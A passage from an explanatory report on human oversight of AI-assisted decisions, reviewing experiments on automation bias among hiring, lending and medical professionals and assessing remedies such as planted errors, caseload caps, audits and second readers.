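The county's 2024 account cites interviews in which some staff said they felt pressure to follow the tool's score, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing with it required.

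### Hiring and lending: a biased adviser and a fair one

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated. The researchers, from the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, first had 528 "applicants" in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could return or keep money lent to them. They used the results to train AI models that recommended whom to hire or lend to.

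The researchers then asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and paid them according to how one of their choices had performed. One group had no AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

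The professionals followed both AIs equally often, so the warning did not make them more sceptical of the biased one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, but their bias based on nationality did not decrease. When they used the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

Yet the professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and reject automation bias as the explanation. The frequent overrides did not protect anyone here, because many of them served the professionals' own preferences. Regulators should be wary of treating a high override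 rate as proof of real review.

These reviewers had much less information than the hotline staff. They saw only the six facts about each applicant that the generic AI used, and could not phone anyone or open a file. The sums at stake were only a few euros. In interviews with 13 of them afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

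### Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the catch rate more directly. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. For each image, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

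| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect a catch rate. The benefits-office example assumed a rate of 0.6, so reviewers who saw 2,000 errors removed 1,200. At the inexperienced radiologists' rate, they would remove about 400.

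The experiment probably isn't a good guide to the exact rate in a working hospital. No patient depended on the ratings, and the AI was wrong in 30% of cases, which would make it a poor product. Radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial, by contrast, often overruled the software. But Dratsch and colleagues compared the same readers with and without a wrong suggestion, so weak radiologists are unlikely to explain the drop.

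*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* found the same pattern in another simulated study, with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below what the professionals achieved without AI advice.

### Doctors reviewing language models

Language models give reasons as well as answers, which might make their mistakes easier to find or more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received sound suggestions, and the other received some in which the researchers had planted serious errors. About 70% in each group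 chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower, despite their training and their freedom to ignore the chatbot.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested a way to help physicians catch AI errors. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other physicians. The trial tested both cues together, so the gain can't be credited to the traffic light alone. The light could also mislead physicians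 by showing green if the three models shared ChatGPT's mistake.

The form of the explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several formats with radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, while a list of possible diagnoses raised the risk of following a wrong suggestion, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. Doctors are more familiar with the list. Perhaps step-by-step reasoning gives them more places to notice a flaw than a list, which mainly offers options to pick from.

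*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less-experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not improve specialists' results. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain, so the physicians who benefit most from such a tool may also be the ones who most need a second check.

Reviewers have done much better with clinical notes. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room can compare the draft with what she remembers, but missing facts are harder for her to notice than wrong ones because nothing in the draft prompts her to look for them.

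Less is known about how carefully clinicians check such notes in practice. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom used these tools. About 41% said they corrected nearly every note, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. The second group may have had notes with fewer errors or read them less closely.

### What raises and lowers the catch rate

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is whether the reviewer had information that the software lacked. Hotline staff had the caller's account and the original records, and clinicians had heard their patients, but the professionals in the hiring experiment had no extra information. A Colorado study that the Allegheny department cites found that child-welfare staff relied less on an algorithm when they had better information from other sources. For the van driver who applied for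 housing benefit, a reviewer would help more by asking for her payslips than by studying the score.

Checking takes time, and people defer more to AI as checking becomes harder. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research linking time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance. *For the record* reviews simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one draft note. ProPublica reported that doctors using Cigna's PxDx system spent 1.2 seconds per claim, too little time to open a file. Doubling a reviewer's caseload from 40 to 80 files in an eight-hour day cuts the time for each file from 12 minutes to six.

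Reviewers can also record a preliminary judgement before they see the software's answer. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, cites experiments in which this improved the decisions that people and software made together. The reviewer has to work through the whole case, so the software saves her little time, and the practice makes most sense where errors are serious.

Formal authority to override a tool is not enough if disagreeing with it is harder than agreeing. In Allegheny, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report but not to investigate it. After the county introduced the tool, the share of top-risk referrals that staff investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The county wanted this increase, and it may well have protected children, but the approval requirement would push staff just as strongly to follow a faulty score. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research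 in which people who expected to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias.

Many reviewers never learn whether their decisions were right, which makes experience much less helpful. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after repeated use and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they had no feedback on their own decisions or the AI's.

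### Remedies, and how well researchers have tested them

Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers have argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them. The evidence for the five remedies below varies, but judging first and the traffic light have at least been tested in experiments.

| Remedy | What it addresses | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted known errors | An unknown catch rate | Tested as a way to measure reviewers |
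| Caseload caps | Too little time per case | Indirect, from research on time pressure |
| Random audits of cases that no one escalated | Errors that trigger no review | Used on real decisions, where they found many errors |
| A second independent reader | Errors that one reader misses | Tested in breast screening and with AI reviewers |
| Logged reasons for skipping a step | Reviews that staff leave out | A proposal with indirect support |

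An office that plants files with known errors in the review queue must remove those files before any letter goes out. The radiology experiment and both ChatGPT trials used planted errors to measure reviewers' performance, but they didn't test whether regular checks of this kind keep reviewers alert.

Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the share that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 60% of 50 planted errors, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. With 200 planted errors, it is about seven. The office should also count the correct decisions that reviewers overturn, since people who know about the test may become too quick to see mistakes.

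How many errors reviewers catch also depends on the kind of error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. A benefits office that tests its reviewers by planting wrong figures, but never by removing a payslip, could therefore overestimate how well they catch errors.

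Without more staff, a caseload cap means that reviewers open fewer files. In the benefits-office example, reviewing half the routed cases and catching 60% of their errors removed as many errors as reviewing all the cases and catching 30%. A cap that halves the number of files is therefore better only if rushed reviewers would catch fewer than 30% of the errors.

None of the experiments above gave one group of reviewers a heavier caseload than another, so they don't provide that figure. The office could find it by planting errors in a slow queue and a fast one. It could also remove more errors by sending the riskiest half of the cases to the slow queue instead of a random half.

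Without relying on appeals, the inspector general found many wrong decisions in a random sample of Medicare Advantage denials, and Michigan found many when it re-examined its fraud findings.

An audit that finds no errors puts a likely upper limit on the true error rate, but that limit depends on how many errors the auditors catch. If they check n random cases and find no errors, the true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), or 1% for 300 cases. If they catch only 60% of the errors in the cases they check, the limit rises to about 1.7%. Auditors should therefore work without seeing the software's output, because seeing it would lower their catch rate, as it does for other reviewers. In Allegheny, a second screener could reread a random sample of the reports that staff closed under the low-risk default, without sending investigators to randomly chosen families.

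**A second independent reader.** Breast screening shows that a second reader can catch more errors. As with the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches, the gain depends on how independently the two work. If each misses a share m of errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, together they catch 84% when their misses are independent, but only 72% when their misses are correlated at 0.5. Showing both reviewers the same wrong AI suggestion makes them more likely to make the same mistake, so at least one should review the case without seeing the suggestion.

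Combining reviewers can catch many more errors when they make different mistakes. Litvak's AI reviewers together found 93 of the planted errors, compared with 71 for the best one alone. False alarms also add up when any reader can raise an objection, but Litvak didn't measure them. A third person who settles disagreements, as in breast screening, keeps many false alarms from becoming decisions.

Many offices already ask staff to log their reasons for overriding the software, when they should ask for reasons for accepting its output. Green mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override, and he wants researchers to evaluate whether this helps. It may reduce careless overrides, but it also makes accepting the output the easiest way to finish a file.

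A log of skipped steps would make skipping take some effort too. An employee who closes a doubtful case without escalating it, or a manager who waives a review, would have to write down why. The research on accountability suggests that this could make people more careful if they believe somebody will read their reasons. If nobody does, staff will soon paste the same sentence into every file. A supervisor could check a sample of 20 entries a month against the case files, which would take four hours at 12 minutes a file.
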